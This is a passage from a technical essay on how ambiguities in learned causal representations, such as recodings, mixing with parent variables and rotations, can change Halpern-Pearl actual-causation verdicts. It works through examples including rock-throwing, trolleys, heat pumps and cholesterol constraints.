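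Ng and colleagues prove identifiability up to the same ambiguity class for nonlinear generators, even when it isn't known which environments changed the same variable. The latent noise must be Gaussian, though its variance may depend on the parents. The theorem also assumes faithfulness, a smooth density that is positive everywhere, and mechanisms that vary enough and aren't linear in every environment. An April 2026 revision of the paper adopts the definition of surrounding parents given above and withdraws a claim that the result was stronger than Jin and Syrgkanis's.

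The proof reconstructs the graph starting from variables that have no effects. Second derivatives of the log density show which variables remain dependent given all the others, but not which one is the cause. With additive Gaussian noise, the log density is quadratic in any variable that has no effects, so its third derivative in that variable is zero, which helps to identify such a variable. One then finds its parents, sets it aside and repeats the procedure. The method needs many environments, at least 14 for a chain of three variables by the paper's count.

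### Why but-for verdicts survive

Suppose the learned coordinates are Ẑᵢ = hᵢ(Zᵢ, Aᵢ), where Aᵢ denotes the causes mixed into Ẑᵢ. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that each true variable is in turn a function of its own learned coordinate and those of its surrounding parents. So for fixed values of Aᵢ, the values of Ẑᵢ and Zᵢ correspond one-to-one.

As with recodings, we must assume that the learned equations match the original ones. The learned equation for Ẑᵢ must recover the true values of the earlier variables, apply the original equation Fᵢ with the same noise, and mix Aᵢ into the result. The learned model then has no new arrows, because any surrounding parent of one of Zᵢ's parents is also a parent of Zᵢ.

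Now set Ẑᵢ to some value c in the actual context. Variables earlier in the causal order don't respond, so the mixed-in causes keep their actual values aᵢ. There is exactly one value x with

hᵢ(x, aᵢ) = c,

so the intervention gives Zᵢ the value x. All later variables follow the translated equations, and the result is the translation of the state that Zᵢ ← x produces in the original model.

As c runs through the non-actual values of Ẑᵢ, x runs through the non-actual values of Zᵢ. If the outcome is anchored, meaning we can identify it independently of the learned coordinates, it fails for some c exactly when it fails for some x, so the actual value of Ẑᵢ is a but-for cause of the outcome if and only if the actual value of Zᵢ is. Every but-for cause is an HP cause, so if the actual value of Ẑᵢ is a but-for cause, the actual value of Zᵢ is an HP cause. The proof uses only the causal order, so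 it also covers linear mixing with ancestors.

Strictly speaking, Zᵢ = zᵢ and Ẑᵢ = ẑᵢ are different events, because other combinations of Zᵢ and Aᵢ can also give Ẑᵢ the value ẑᵢ. They are the same event when Aᵢ is not mixed into Ẑᵢ, as with an agent's logged action.

### Freezing a mixed coordinate

The proof depends on the mixed-in causes keeping their actual values. An HP witness often changes one of those causes while freezing the variable itself. If the causes change from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while Ẑᵢ stays at its actual value, the true variable takes the value x that satisfies

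hᵢ(x, aᵢ′) = hᵢ(zᵢ, aᵢ).

In general x differs from zᵢ, so holding the coordinate fixed changes the value of Zᵢ. In the original model, this amounts to freezing Zᵢ at a value it didn't actually have, which the modified definition forbids.

The bottle model shows where this can happen.

| Variable | Parents | Direct effects | Surrounding parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST (Suzy throws) | none | SH | none |
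| BT (Billy throws) | none | BH | none |
| SH (Suzy's rock hits) | ST | BH, BS | none |
| BH (Billy's rock hits) | BT, SH | BS | SH |
| BS (the bottle shatters) | SH, BH | none | SH, BH |

Suzy's throw counts as a cause because we can hold BH fixed while SH changes, but SH is the one variable that can be mixed into BH. Replacing BH with P = SH xor BH satisfies the surrounded-node condition and leaves the graph unchanged, but the calculation for the recoded model showed that Suzy's throw is then only part of a cause. Billy's throw, which was neither a cause nor part of one, becomes part of a cause, and so a full cause under the two looser definitions. Both verdicts can therefore change even when the graph is recovered exactly.

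The theorems concern continuous variables with noise, so the binary bottle model is only an analogue. The earlier version with forces is closer. Suzy's force S affects both Billy's force R and the shattering, so the total force T = S + R also mixes R with a surrounding parent.

The graph helps identify which freezes are safe. A witness remains valid after the mixing if, in the imagined situation, every cause that may be mixed into a frozen variable still has its actual value. The frozen coordinate and the true variable then both have their actual values, so the freeze is equivalent in both models. This condition always holds for frozen variables without surrounding parents.

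An extra effect can also protect a variable from being mixed with its causes. Suppose Billy's rock chips when it hits the bottle, and the model includes the chip as a variable C = BH. Suzy's hit doesn't directly affect C, so SH is no longer a surrounding parent of BH. If the system still used P, the equation for the chip would be C = P xor Q, where Q = SH. This would add an arrow from Suzy's hit to the chip in Billy's rock, which the true graph doesn't have.

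### When the outcome itself is mixed

Outcomes are especially vulnerable to this mixing because they usually have no effects in the model, and every parent of a variable with no effects is a surrounding parent.

In the forest-fire model FF = L ∨ MD, the lightning and the match were each part of a cause. Suppose the system mixes the lightning into the fire's coordinate:

B = FF xor L = MD ∧ ¬L.

B is 1 if the match alone starts a fire, and its parents are L and MD, just as FF's were. There is a fire when B and L differ. B is actually 0, and if we freeze it there and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is now a cause by itself. Removing the match doesn't prevent the fire, whichever variables we freeze. The match is also no longer part of a cause, because any larger set of changes that prevents the fire includes a change to L or B that would prevent it alone.

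If the system mixes in the match instead, the verdicts on the lightning and the match swap. Halpern obtained similar verdicts by adding variables for how the fire started. The learned model here has the same three-variable graph as the original, so a reader couldn't tell them apart by counting variables or comparing arrows.

Keeping a separate record of the fire as a variable in the model prevents this. Knowing which combinations of L and B amount to a fire isn't enough, because one could still freeze B.

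### A mediated effect that looks direct

Mixing can also change how a cause appears to work without changing whether it is a cause. Suppose Z₁ is how far a valve is open and Z₂ is the pressure in a tank, with

Z₂ = 2Z₁ + U.

The strain on the tank's wall is Y = Z₂ + V, and the tank bursts if Y exceeds 1. In the actual case, Z₁ = 1 and both noise terms are 0, so Z₂ = 2 and the tank bursts. With V = 0, it bursts exactly when the pressure Z₂ exceeds 1.

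Suppose the system replaces the pressure with Ẑ₂ = Z₂ − 2Z₁, the part of the pressure that the valve doesn't account for. This coordinate equals U, so its actual value is 0, and the equation for the strain becomes Y = Ẑ₂ + 2Z₁ + V.

| Intervention | With Z₁ and Z₂ | With Z₁ and Ẑ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Close the valve (Z₁ ← 0) | Z₂ = 0, no burst | Ẑ₂ = 0, no burst |
| Change only the second variable | Z₂ ← 0, no burst | Ẑ₂ ← −2, no burst |
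| Close the valve and freeze the second variable | Z₂ = 2, burst | Ẑ₂ = 0, no burst |

Both but-for verdicts are unchanged in the first two rows, but the answers in the third row differ. In the original model, the valve affects the tank only through the pressure, so closing it makes no difference once we hold the pressure fixed. In the learned model, closing the valve prevents the burst even when we hold the other coordinate fixed, so the valve seems to act on the wall directly. An engineer who relied on this model might look for a second route from the valve to the wall.

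Mixing a variable with its parents or ancestors allows this recoding, because the valve is a cause of the pressure. The surrounded-node results exclude it, because the pressure affects the strain but the valve doesn't affect the strain directly.

This protection depends on including the strain in the learned graph. Suppose the system recovers only Z₁ and Z₂, and someone records the strain separately. The pressure then has no effects among the recovered variables, so the valve becomes a surrounding parent. One permitted coordinate is Z₂ − Z₁, which equals Z₁ + U and so keeps the arrow from the valve. If we hold this coordinate at its actual value of 1 and close the valve, the pressure falls to 1, the strain is also 1 and the tank doesn't burst, so the valve again seems to have a direct effect. Fitting the strain together with the other variables rules this coordinate out, provided the larger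 system still meets the theorem's assumptions.

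## Affine maps and other mixing across variables

Many identifiability results leave an affine ambiguity, Ẑ = ΛZ + b, where Λ may be any invertible matrix or, in some cases, any rotation. Unlike mixing inside blocks or mixing with causes, this ambiguity does not limit which variables can end up in the same coordinate, so one coordinate may combine unrelated variables. This can change even but-for verdicts.

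### Why Gaussian variables leave rotations

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network that learns by predicting the representation of one observation from that of a related one, such as the next frame of a video, without reconstructing any pixels. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a version with two training goals. Related observations should have similar representations, and the representations as a whole should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The true latent variables are independent standard Gaussians, and each changes between the two observations by

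Z′ = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise. They prove that the best possible representation is Ẑ = QZ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation that may include a reflection.

The proof splits each learned coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has correlation ρ between the two observations, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the two representations less similar, so the best representation is linear. A linear map that turns one standard Gaussian into another must be orthogonal. Every rotation remains possible, as in factor analysis, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin.

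*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no test of the distribution alone can detect a rotation of such variables. In its example, a household robot must slide a cup to the left while keeping a nearby knife still. If one learned coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that coordinate moves the knife as well.

High scores in experiments don't rule out mixing. Klindt and LeCun's team recovered up to 2,048 latent variables with an R² above 0.999, but this R² measures how well a weighted sum of the learned coordinates predicts each true variable, so it can be perfect even when every coordinate is a mixture. Representations learned from real data may not recover the variables even up to this kind of mixing. On images of a simulated robot arm, R² was as high as 0.95 when the joint angles followed a Gaussian distribution, but never exceeded 0.5 when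 the images came from an arm pursuing goals.

Adding actions leaves the same ambiguity. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study a state z that changes from one moment to the next by z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where a is the action. If the actions vary enough in each state and the true variables are sufficiently predictable, the learned model predicts the next state by

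F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa,

where y = Qz is the learned state. Every orthogonal Q gives equally good predictions.

The rotation can also make unconnected variables look connected. Suppose two variables never affect each other, and at each time step the first keeps 0.9 of its value and the second keeps 0.5. If the learned coordinates are their sum and difference, each divided by √2, then each new coordinate equals 0.7 times its own previous value plus 0.2 times the other's, so the learned model has two arrows that the original lacks.

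Several other results allow stretching and shearing as well as rotation:

- *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) reaches an affine ambiguity for systems that jump between several kinds of dynamics.
- *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves that one affine map relates the true and learned variables both with and without interventions.
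- *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) recovers the task-relevant part of a state up to an affine map, and the whole state only up to an invertible one.

Papers also define identifiability differently. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) rescales the latent variables to a standard form and compares models with a measure that ignores rotations. A model can therefore be "exactly identifiable" in that paper's sense even if its latent variables are determined only up to an arbitrary rotation.

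### Which affine maps are harmless

An affine map is harmless if Λ has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and each column. Every learned variable is then a rescaled and shifted copy of one true variable,

Ẑⱼ = λⱼZ_π(j) + bⱼ,

which is a reordering combined with elementwise recodings. All HP verdicts carry over if the equations and contexts match.

The only orthogonal matrices of this form are the signed permutations, which reorder the variables and flip the signs of some of them. There are eight for two variables and 48 for three, out of infinitely many orthogonal matrices.

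Zheng and colleagues designed DSReg to narrow the rotations to signed permutations by searching for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between learned coordinates and measurements. Suppose one variable controls an object's position and another its colour, and they affect different sets of measurements. After a rotation that mixes the two variables, each coordinate affects both sets, which adds dependencies.

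Zheng and colleagues prove that this leaves only signed permutations if no two latent variables affect exactly the same measurements and no dependencies cancel out. The sets of measurements that two variables affect may overlap, and one may contain the other. But if the sets are identical, a rotation that mixes only those two variables cannot be detected. An object's horizontal and vertical positions might fail the condition, since both can affect every pixel that the object might cover.

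*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* instead assumes that the causal graph and the intervention targets are known. It warns that without further assumptions, the components that explain the most variance may not be the latent variables.

### Two power supplies and two trolleys

A hospital ward has two power supplies, A and B, and its lights stay on if either supply works. Both are on, so A = B = 1 and L = A ∨ B = 1. As with the lightning and the match, neither supply alone is a cause of the lights being on, but each is part of a cause.

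Suppose a learned representation keeps A but replaces B with D = A xor B, which is 1 when exactly one supply is on. The actual values are A = 1 and D = 0, and the equation for the lights becomes L = A ∨ D. If the context sets A and D directly, then setting A to 0 leaves D at 0, so both supplies are off and the lights go out. A = 1 is now a but-for cause by itself, although A is the same variable as before.

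The problem may not show up in the data. If A and B behave like two independent fair coins, so do A and D.

The mixing can also turn an irrelevant event into a cause. Two trolleys on parallel tracks are each 1 metre from their starting points, so Z₁ = Z₂ = 1. An alarm sounds if the first trolley is more than 0.5 metres along its track. The second trolley has no effect on the alarm, so Z₂ = 1 is neither a cause of the alarm sounding nor part of one.

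An affine map can replace Z₁ with the sum S = Z₁ + Z₂ and keep Z₂. The alarm then sounds if S − Z₂ is more than 0.5. Suppose again that the context sets both variables directly.

| Change | Other variable | First trolley | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set Z₂ to 2 | Z₁ stays at 1 | 1 m | sounds |
| Set Z₂ to 2 | S stays at 2 | 0 m | silent |

In the second row, the only way to move the second trolley forward by a metre without changing the sum is to move the first trolley back by a metre. So Z₂ = 1 is a but-for cause of the alarm. (Setting Z₂ to 0 would not silence it, but the but-for test needs only one alternative value that does.)

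In both examples, "everything else held fixed" has changed its meaning, because what stays the same in a but-for test depends on the other variables. Switching off the first supply leaves the second on if the variables are A and B, but if they are A and D, it keeps the two supplies in agreement, so the second goes off too.

A sum can be a sensible choice of variable. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) describes several masses connected by springs, with random forces acting on each. The motion of their centre of mass depends only on the sum of the outside forces, so someone interested in that motion can ignore the individual masses. If the two trolleys weigh the same, S is twice the position of their centre of mass, which makes it a good variable for explaining where the centre of mass is but a bad one for explaining the alarm.

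### How the angle of a rotation changes a verdict

A rotation of the latent variables usually spreads each original variable over several coordinates, so an event such as Z₂ = 1 no longer has a single-variable counterpart. A rotation can also change the verdict on an event that it does not alter.

Suppose a switch X turns on a heat pump, and a spare heat pump runs when the switch is off. Their outputs are Z₁ = X and Z₂ = 1 − X, where a positive output warms the room and a negative one would cool it. The room is warm if the total output Z₁ + Z₂ is more than 0.5. The switch is on (X = 1), so Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 0.

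The switch is not a but-for cause of the warmth, because the spare pump would have taken over. But if we freeze Z₂ at 0 and turn off the switch, neither pump runs and the room is cold, so the switch is a cause.

Now rotate the two outputs by an angle θ between 0° and 90°:

V₁ = Z₁ cos θ + Z₂ sin θ
V₂ = −Z₁ sin θ + Z₂ cos θ

The learned model has V₁ and V₂ in place of Z₁ and Z₂, and each depends directly on the switch. Turning the switch off gives a total output of 2 sin² θ if V₂ is frozen and 2 cos² θ if V₁ is frozen.

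| Angle | Total output with V₁ frozen | Total output with V₂ frozen | Verdict on the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | cause |
| 20° | 1.77 | 0.23 | cause |
| 45° | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 70° | 0.23 | 1.77 | cause |
| 90° | 0 | 2 | cause |

Under the modified definition, the switch is a cause at angles up to 30° and from 60°, but not between them. At 45°, the two coordinates are the total output and the difference between the outputs, up to scale and sign. The total is the same with and without the switch, and neither coordinate records that the spare pump was off.

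This example only shows what a rotation does to a freeze. The theorems above don't apply to it directly, because the heat pump variables aren't Gaussian. A method that left the rotation angle undetermined would also leave the verdict on the switch undetermined, even if a log recorded exactly when someone pressed the switch.

Rotations are harmless for some other uses of a learned model. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner finds the same best actions, at the same cost, in the learned coordinates as in the true ones if rotating the state never changes the cost. This includes tasks such as reaching a goal by the shortest path. In their tests on the simulated arm, straight-line plans made with the Gaussian-trained representation cost about the same as plans made with the true joint angles. In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's terms, such a plan is identifiable even though the variables are not.

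Verdicts are less robust, even for outcomes that rotations don't affect, because HP tests change or freeze individual coordinates, while the planner's cost depends on the state as a whole. Suppose the true state is (1, 1) and the outcome is that the state is more than 1.2 units from the origin. Setting either variable to 0 would reduce the distance from about 1.41 to 1, so both are but-for causes. After a 45° rotation, the state is about (1.41, 0), and changing the second coordinate can only increase the distance, so only the first coordinate is a cause.

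### Where the boundary lies

Among all invertible maps, affine or not, only reorderings combined with elementwise recodings preserve the verdicts on every possible outcome. We have already proved that these maps do so, and it remains to show that any other invertible map changes a verdict.

Suppose both representations have n variables, each with at least two values, and T is a bijection between their states. The first step is to show that some original variable depends on at least two new ones unless T only reorders the variables and recodes each one separately.

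Suppose instead that each original variable depends on only one new variable. If two original variables depended on the same new variable, some new variable would affect no original variable, because there are n of each. Changing it would change the new state but not the original state, which is impossible because T is a bijection. So each original variable depends on a different new variable. Each of these dependences must also be invertible, since otherwise T would merge states or leave some out. T is therefore a reordering with elementwise recodings after all.

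For the second step, let Zᵢ be an original variable that depends on two new variables, Ẑⱼ and Ẑₖ. Then two new states differ only in Ẑⱼ but give Zᵢ different values, a and b. Two other states differ only in Ẑₖ and give Zᵢ different values, a′ and b′. Let C be a set that contains exactly one of a and b and exactly one of a′ and b′. Such a set always exists for two pairs of distinct values. Let the context set every original variable directly, and let the outcome Y be 1 if Zᵢ is in C and 0 otherwise.

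In the original model, Zᵢ is a but-for cause of Y's value in every context, and no other original variable is a cause or part of one. Now suppose the actual state in the new model is one of the two that differ only in Ẑⱼ. Changing Ẑⱼ while holding the other new variables at their actual values gives the other state and changes Y, so Ẑⱼ is a cause of Y's value in that case. By the same argument, Ẑₖ is a cause in another case.

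No fixed one-to-one matching between the original and new variables makes the verdicts agree in both cases. If the matching pairs Ẑⱼ with a variable other than Zᵢ, that variable never causes Y, so the verdicts differ in the first case. If it pairs Ẑⱼ with Zᵢ, then it does not pair Zᵢ with Ẑₖ, so the verdicts differ in the second case.

This argument requires only a correct translation of the outcome. It doesn't depend on the equations that relate the new variables to each other, because freezing all but one of those variables overrides the equations.

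Zaghw and colleagues' theorem about blocks gives the same boundary when every block contains one variable. The theorem concerns abstractions, so connecting it to HP verdicts still requires the argument about outcomes.

A map outside the boundary may still preserve a particular verdict. The verdict on the switch did not change under rotations of up to 30°. With the trolleys, even a 1° rotation formally makes the second coordinate a cause of the alarm, but silencing the alarm would require changing that coordinate by almost 29 metres. The HP definitions allow any alternative value, however unrealistic. If the model allowed only realistic positions, a small enough rotation would not change this verdict.

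### Carrying the interventions along

One might object that no invertible map can change a causal fact, so the verdicts must have changed because of a bad translation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides the theory for this objection. Its "bijective translation" is the model with equations T ∘ F ∘ T⁻¹, which Zaghw and colleagues also use. This model converts a new state to the old variables, applies the old equations and converts the result back. It agrees with the original model as long as one also translates the interventions.

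Their example is a model of "and" that stores two binary inputs as a pair of numbers rotated by 20°. Undoing the rotation gives a simpler model in which each stored number equals one input. Setting the first of these numbers to 0 changes the rotated pair to a value that depends on the second input. If both inputs are 1, the pair changes from about (1.28, 0.60) to about (0.34, 0.94). If the second input is 0, the pair becomes (0, 0).

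A translated intervention may copy one variable into another. In Zaghw and colleagues' example, T replaces two binary variables (X₁, X₂) with (Y₁, Y₂) = (X₁ xor X₂, X₂). Setting X₁ to 0 then means copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁. Similarly, switching off supply B in the hospital makes D a copy of A, and moving the first trolley back to its starting point makes S a copy of Z₂.

If the HP definitions allowed these copying operations, the verdicts would carry over. Supply A would again be only part of a cause, and the second trolley would again be irrelevant. But the HP definitions set variables to constants. Applying them to the new coordinates involves holding D at 0, which in the old coordinates means that B copies A. Geiger and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that this would have the same result as switching off A while B stays on.

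The objection is right that the two models can describe the same system, but this doesn't help someone who has only the learned representation. They would need to know T to decide which copying operations to allow, and the identifiability theorem leaves T undetermined. Researchers who study the inside of a neural network, the main application of Geiger and colleagues' theory, can however carry out the translated interventions, because they can measure and change every neuron and they choose T themselves.

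The algebra of interventions isn't enough to identify the original variables either. Geiger and colleagues observe that when interventions set variables to constants, those on different variables can be applied in any order, and a later intervention on the same variable cancels an earlier one. The translated interventions also have both properties.

Some interventions do keep their form under affine maps. Kekić and colleagues use shift interventions, which are soft interventions that add a constant to a variable's equation. If Ẑ = ΛZ + b, adding i to the equation for Zₗ adds i times the l-th column of Λ to the new equations, and this vector is the same in every state. For example, pushing the second trolley forward by a metre adds 1 to both S and Z₂.

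A shift of a fixed size cannot freeze a variable, because a freeze has to cancel whatever the variable's causes would have done, and this differs between imagined situations. Kekić and colleagues avoid interventions that set a variable to a constant because these can mask the effects of other interventions. The HP definitions rely on this masking, since holding BH at 0 stops Billy's rock from breaking the bottle when Suzy does not throw.

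### Equations for the new variables

Knowing T doesn't determine a unique equation for each new variable. In the trolley example, let U₁ and U₂ be the background factors that set the two positions, so that Z₁ = U₁ and Z₂ = U₂. Two equations for S give the right sum as long as nobody intervenes:

- S = U₁ + U₂
- S = U₁ + Z₂

The first equation comes from Geiger and colleagues' formula. With it, setting Z₂ to 2 leaves S at 2, so the first trolley moves back to 0 and the alarm is silent. With the second equation, the same change raises S to 3, the first trolley stays at 1 and the alarm sounds. So Z₂ = 1 is a but-for cause only with the first equation.

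The second equation matches what happens when someone pushes the second trolley. The proof that mixing with causes preserves but-for verdicts also assumes this kind of equation, so that result doesn't conflict with this example. But the HP verdict still changes under the second equation. Freezing S at 2 while setting Z₂ to 2 again turns off the alarm, so Z₂ = 1 is a cause with S as its witness. Similarly, in the hospital example, if D's equation responds to A, supply A is no longer a but-for cause, but it is still a cause by itself because D can be frozen at 0.

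The translated equations may also contain loops, which the HP definitions exclude. Geiger and colleagues note that moving between levels of description generally creates cycles, even in models that had none. A simple change of coordinates can do so too. Suppose the spare heat pump responds to the main pump instead of the switch, so Z₁ = X and Z₂ = 1 − Z₁. Let H be the total output and G the difference Z₁ − Z₂. The formula gives

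H = X + 1 − (H + G)/2
G = X − 1 + (H + G)/2

H and G now depend on each other and on themselves. Solving the equations gives H = 1 and G = 2X − 1, which could serve as a model without loops. The two models give the same results whether the switch is on or off, but they can give different results when we freeze a variable. If we turn off the switch and freeze G at its actual value of 1, the model with loops gives H = 1/3 and a cold room, while the model without loops gives H = 1 and a warm room. The switch is a cause of the warmth in the model with loops, if we extend the HP test to it, but is neither a cause nor part of one in the model without loops.

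## Whether anything singles out the right variables

If mixing variables can change a verdict, there are two possibilities. Some sets of variables may be better than others for questions about causes, in which case the verdicts from the worse sets are mistakes. Or verdicts may hold only relative to a choice of variables, in which case "Suzy's throw caused the shattering" is incomplete until someone names the variables. Both positions have trouble with recodings such as the one that replaced BH ("Billy's rock hits the intact bottle") with P = SH xor BH, after which Suzy's throw no longer counted as a cause.

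### Rules for choosing variables

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that no set of variables is uniquely correct, so the choice is partly subjective. But in their view, once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident, for example, has to justify the model behind that claim, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest some rules for such arguments.

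One rule is that the values of different variables must not be logically related. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying "hello" did not cause her to say it loudly. A model with one variable for "says hello" and another for "says hello loudly" would allow a meaningless intervention that sets the first to 0 and the second to 1.

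The values of a single variable, on the other hand, must be mutually exclusive. Halpern and Hitchcock consider replacing SH and BH with one variable H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. This breaks the rule because both rocks could hit, or neither. It also prevents separate interventions on the two hits, and Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. The bundled variable H = (SH, BH) from the discussion of blocks has four mutually exclusive values, but it still prevents separate interventions.

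These rules can affect real disputes. An engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right one. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives on time. With variables for "train on the left track" and "train on the right track", the switch is a cause of the arrival under the modified definition: hold the right-track variable at 0, undo the switch, and the train is on neither track. Halpern and Hitchcock object that the two variables are not independent, since the train can't be on both tracks at once, and recommend variables for whether each track is blocked. Neither track was actually blocked, so under the modified definition the switch is then not a cause. (Under the 2005 definition, which they use, it still is, because one may suppose that the right track had been blocked.)

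Loops in the equations are another sign that the variables may be badly chosen. Suppose a camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start a fire. With one variable F for "a fire at some time", the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. Separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June remove the problem. The rule against loops does not exclude the total and difference of the two heat pumps' outputs as variables. It excludes their translated equations, which depended on each other, but the same variables also had a second set of equations without loops.

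### How many mixed coordinates the rules exclude

A simple way to apply the rules is to check whether the new variables can take every combination of values. Suppose X and Y are binary variables that can take all four combinations.

| New variables | Combinations of values | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y and X − Y | 9 | 4 |
| X and X + Y | 6 | 4 |
| X and X xor Y | 4 | 4 |

Sums and differences fail because some combinations of their values are impossible. If X and Y are binary and X + Y = 2, both are 1 and their difference must be 0. An intervention that sets the sum to 2 and the difference to 1 therefore makes no sense, just as someone cannot say a loud "hello" while saying nothing. Every permutation of the four joint states passes, including the sixteen that mix the variables, such as the xor recoding. With three binary variables, 40,320 recodings pass, but only 48 of them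 simply reorder the variables or relabel their values.

If D = X xor Y, then Y = X xor D, so D can be defined from X and Y, and Y from X and D. Anyone who calls D artificial because it is defined in terms of X and Y therefore has the same reason to call Y artificial. Under the rule, X, Y and D cannot all appear in one model, since any two of them fix the third, but the rule gives no reason to prefer any pair.

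For continuous variables, the result depends on their ranges. If each variable has a limited range, the possible states form a box. An invertible linear map sends the edges of the box to the edges of the new region, and every combination of new values is possible only if those edges are parallel to the new axes. Each column of the matrix must then have exactly one nonzero entry, so the map can only reorder and rescale the variables. The rule therefore excludes every affine map that mixes variables with limited ranges. But it allows every rotation of Gaussian variables, because their ranges are unlimited. It also allows some nonlinear mixing of variables with limited ranges. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, replacing y with y^(1+x) mixes the two but leaves every combination possible.

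It would be a mistake to judge the variables by which combinations of their values occur in the data. SH and BH are never both 1, whoever throws, because once Suzy's rock has broken the bottle, Billy's can't hit it intact. SH and P also show only three of their four combinations, and the missing one matters only when somebody intervenes.

Halpern and Hitchcock also conclude from the bottle story that, to represent one event as preempting another, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. P doesn't qualify because it is 1 whichever rock breaks the bottle, but SH does. The model with SH and P therefore meets this condition, but it still treats both throws alike, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

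### Rival variables in one model

A modeller who can't decide between two sets of variables might want to include both. Standard causal models don't allow this, because they permit any combination of interventions. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, give the example of cholesterol, where low-density and high-density cholesterol add up to the total (in a simplified version with only these two kinds):

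LDL + HDL = TOT

Nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and TOT to 180, because LDL and HDL alone add up to 190. The extended models therefore have a list of permitted states as well as equations, and some variables may have no equation. An intervention can lead only to permitted states.

Suppose a model records temperature in both Celsius (TC) and Fahrenheit (TF), with the conversion formula as a constraint. The context sets TC to 35, and a patient gets heatstroke if TC is 40 or more. If we set TF to 104, the equation for TC still holds it at 35, so no state satisfies both the equation and the constraint. We therefore need a new operation, disconnecting TC, which removes its equation and lets the constraint determine its value. TC then becomes 40 and the patient gets heatstroke.

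With two temperature scales, there is only one variable we can disconnect, but with cholesterol we can choose between LDL and HDL. Suppose LDL is 120 and HDL is 70, and someone lowers the total from 190 to 180. If we disconnect LDL, it falls to 110. If we disconnect HDL instead, it falls to 60. LDL contributes to plaque in the arteries and HDL helps to clear it, so the first change is good for the patient and the second is bad. Beckers and colleagues therefore call an intervention on the total ambiguous.

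The same framework can express both sides of the dispute about mixed coordinates. In the trolley example, replacing the first trolley's position Z₁ with the sum S = Z₁ + Z₂ made the second trolley a cause of an alarm that depended only on Z₁. In a model that contains all three variables, with equations for Z₁ and Z₂ and a constraint that determines S, moving the second trolley forward raises S and leaves the alarm on. Moving it silences the alarm only if one also disconnects Z₁ and holds S at its actual value.

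If HP witnesses could disconnect any variable, the second trolley would become a cause of an alarm it has nothing to do with. If they could not, the verdict would depend on which variables have equations, and a modeller could give equations to S and Z₂ and let the constraint determine Z₁. Constraints do not resolve the disagreement, but they make it precise by turning it into a question about which quantities have mechanisms of their own.

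### The case for relativity

A relativist can accept all this. On an interventionist view, causal claims are about what would happen if one changed some things and held others fixed, so they require a list of those things. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that people often choose different lists for good reasons. After a traffic accident, an engineer may blame the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the nearby pub, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Each can be right, and the effects of interventions remain objective.

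But these four people do not contradict each other, because a single model could include the road, the training, the pub and the breakup, each as a cause. The model with SH and BH and the model with SH and P, however, give opposite answers about the same throw, and no standard model that obeys the rules can contain all three variables. A relativist can consistently reply that "cause relative to SH and BH" and "cause relative to SH and P" are different relations, so the models do not contradict each other. But somebody who has to assign blame then needs a reason to care about one relation rather than the other. A human modeller's purposes might supply that reason, whereas a learned representation may have coordinates that nobody chose for any purpose.

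In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald argues that actual causation is relative to more than the choice of variables. Philosophers generally agree that a good model must at least be accurate, but she shows that even a model's accuracy depends on which possibilities one considers.

Two lamps share a switch that closes one circuit or the other with a single piece of copper wire. The lamps can't both be on, so "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" must be values of one variable. If we allow for a second piece of wire, both lamps could be on, and the two events need separate variables. The rules for choosing variables therefore give different results for the same lamps, depending on whether we allow for a second wire.

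The equations can also be true relative to some possibilities and false relative to others. In another of McDonald's examples, Alice, a pigeon, pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. A model with the variable "the chip is red" is accurate if the chip could only have been scarlet or cyan, because any red chip would then be scarlet. If the chip could have been any colour, the model is inaccurate, because Alice would have ignored a crimson one.

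The test for mixed coordinates has the same weakness. If each trolley's track is 2 metres long, S = 1 and Z₂ = 2 can't both hold, because the first trolley would be a metre behind the start of its track. S and Z₂ therefore fail the test. But if the tracks could have extended indefinitely in both directions, every combination would be possible and S and Z₂ would pass. The xor recodings pass whenever all combinations of the original values are possible.

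McDonald mainly argues against the usual way of removing relativity to a model, which is to call an event a cause outright if at least one good model makes it one. The chip's being red would then be a cause of Alice's pecking, although red seems too general. This rule can also make unrelated events causes. Suppose the Prince of Wales promises to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. If the greenhouse is open only while the biscuits are out at the far end of the palace, he can do only one or the other, and a model that takes those arrangements as fixed makes his eating biscuits a cause of the plant's death. Mixed coordinates make this problem worse because they would add the second trolley to the causes of the alarm.

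### Verdicts that change as variables are added

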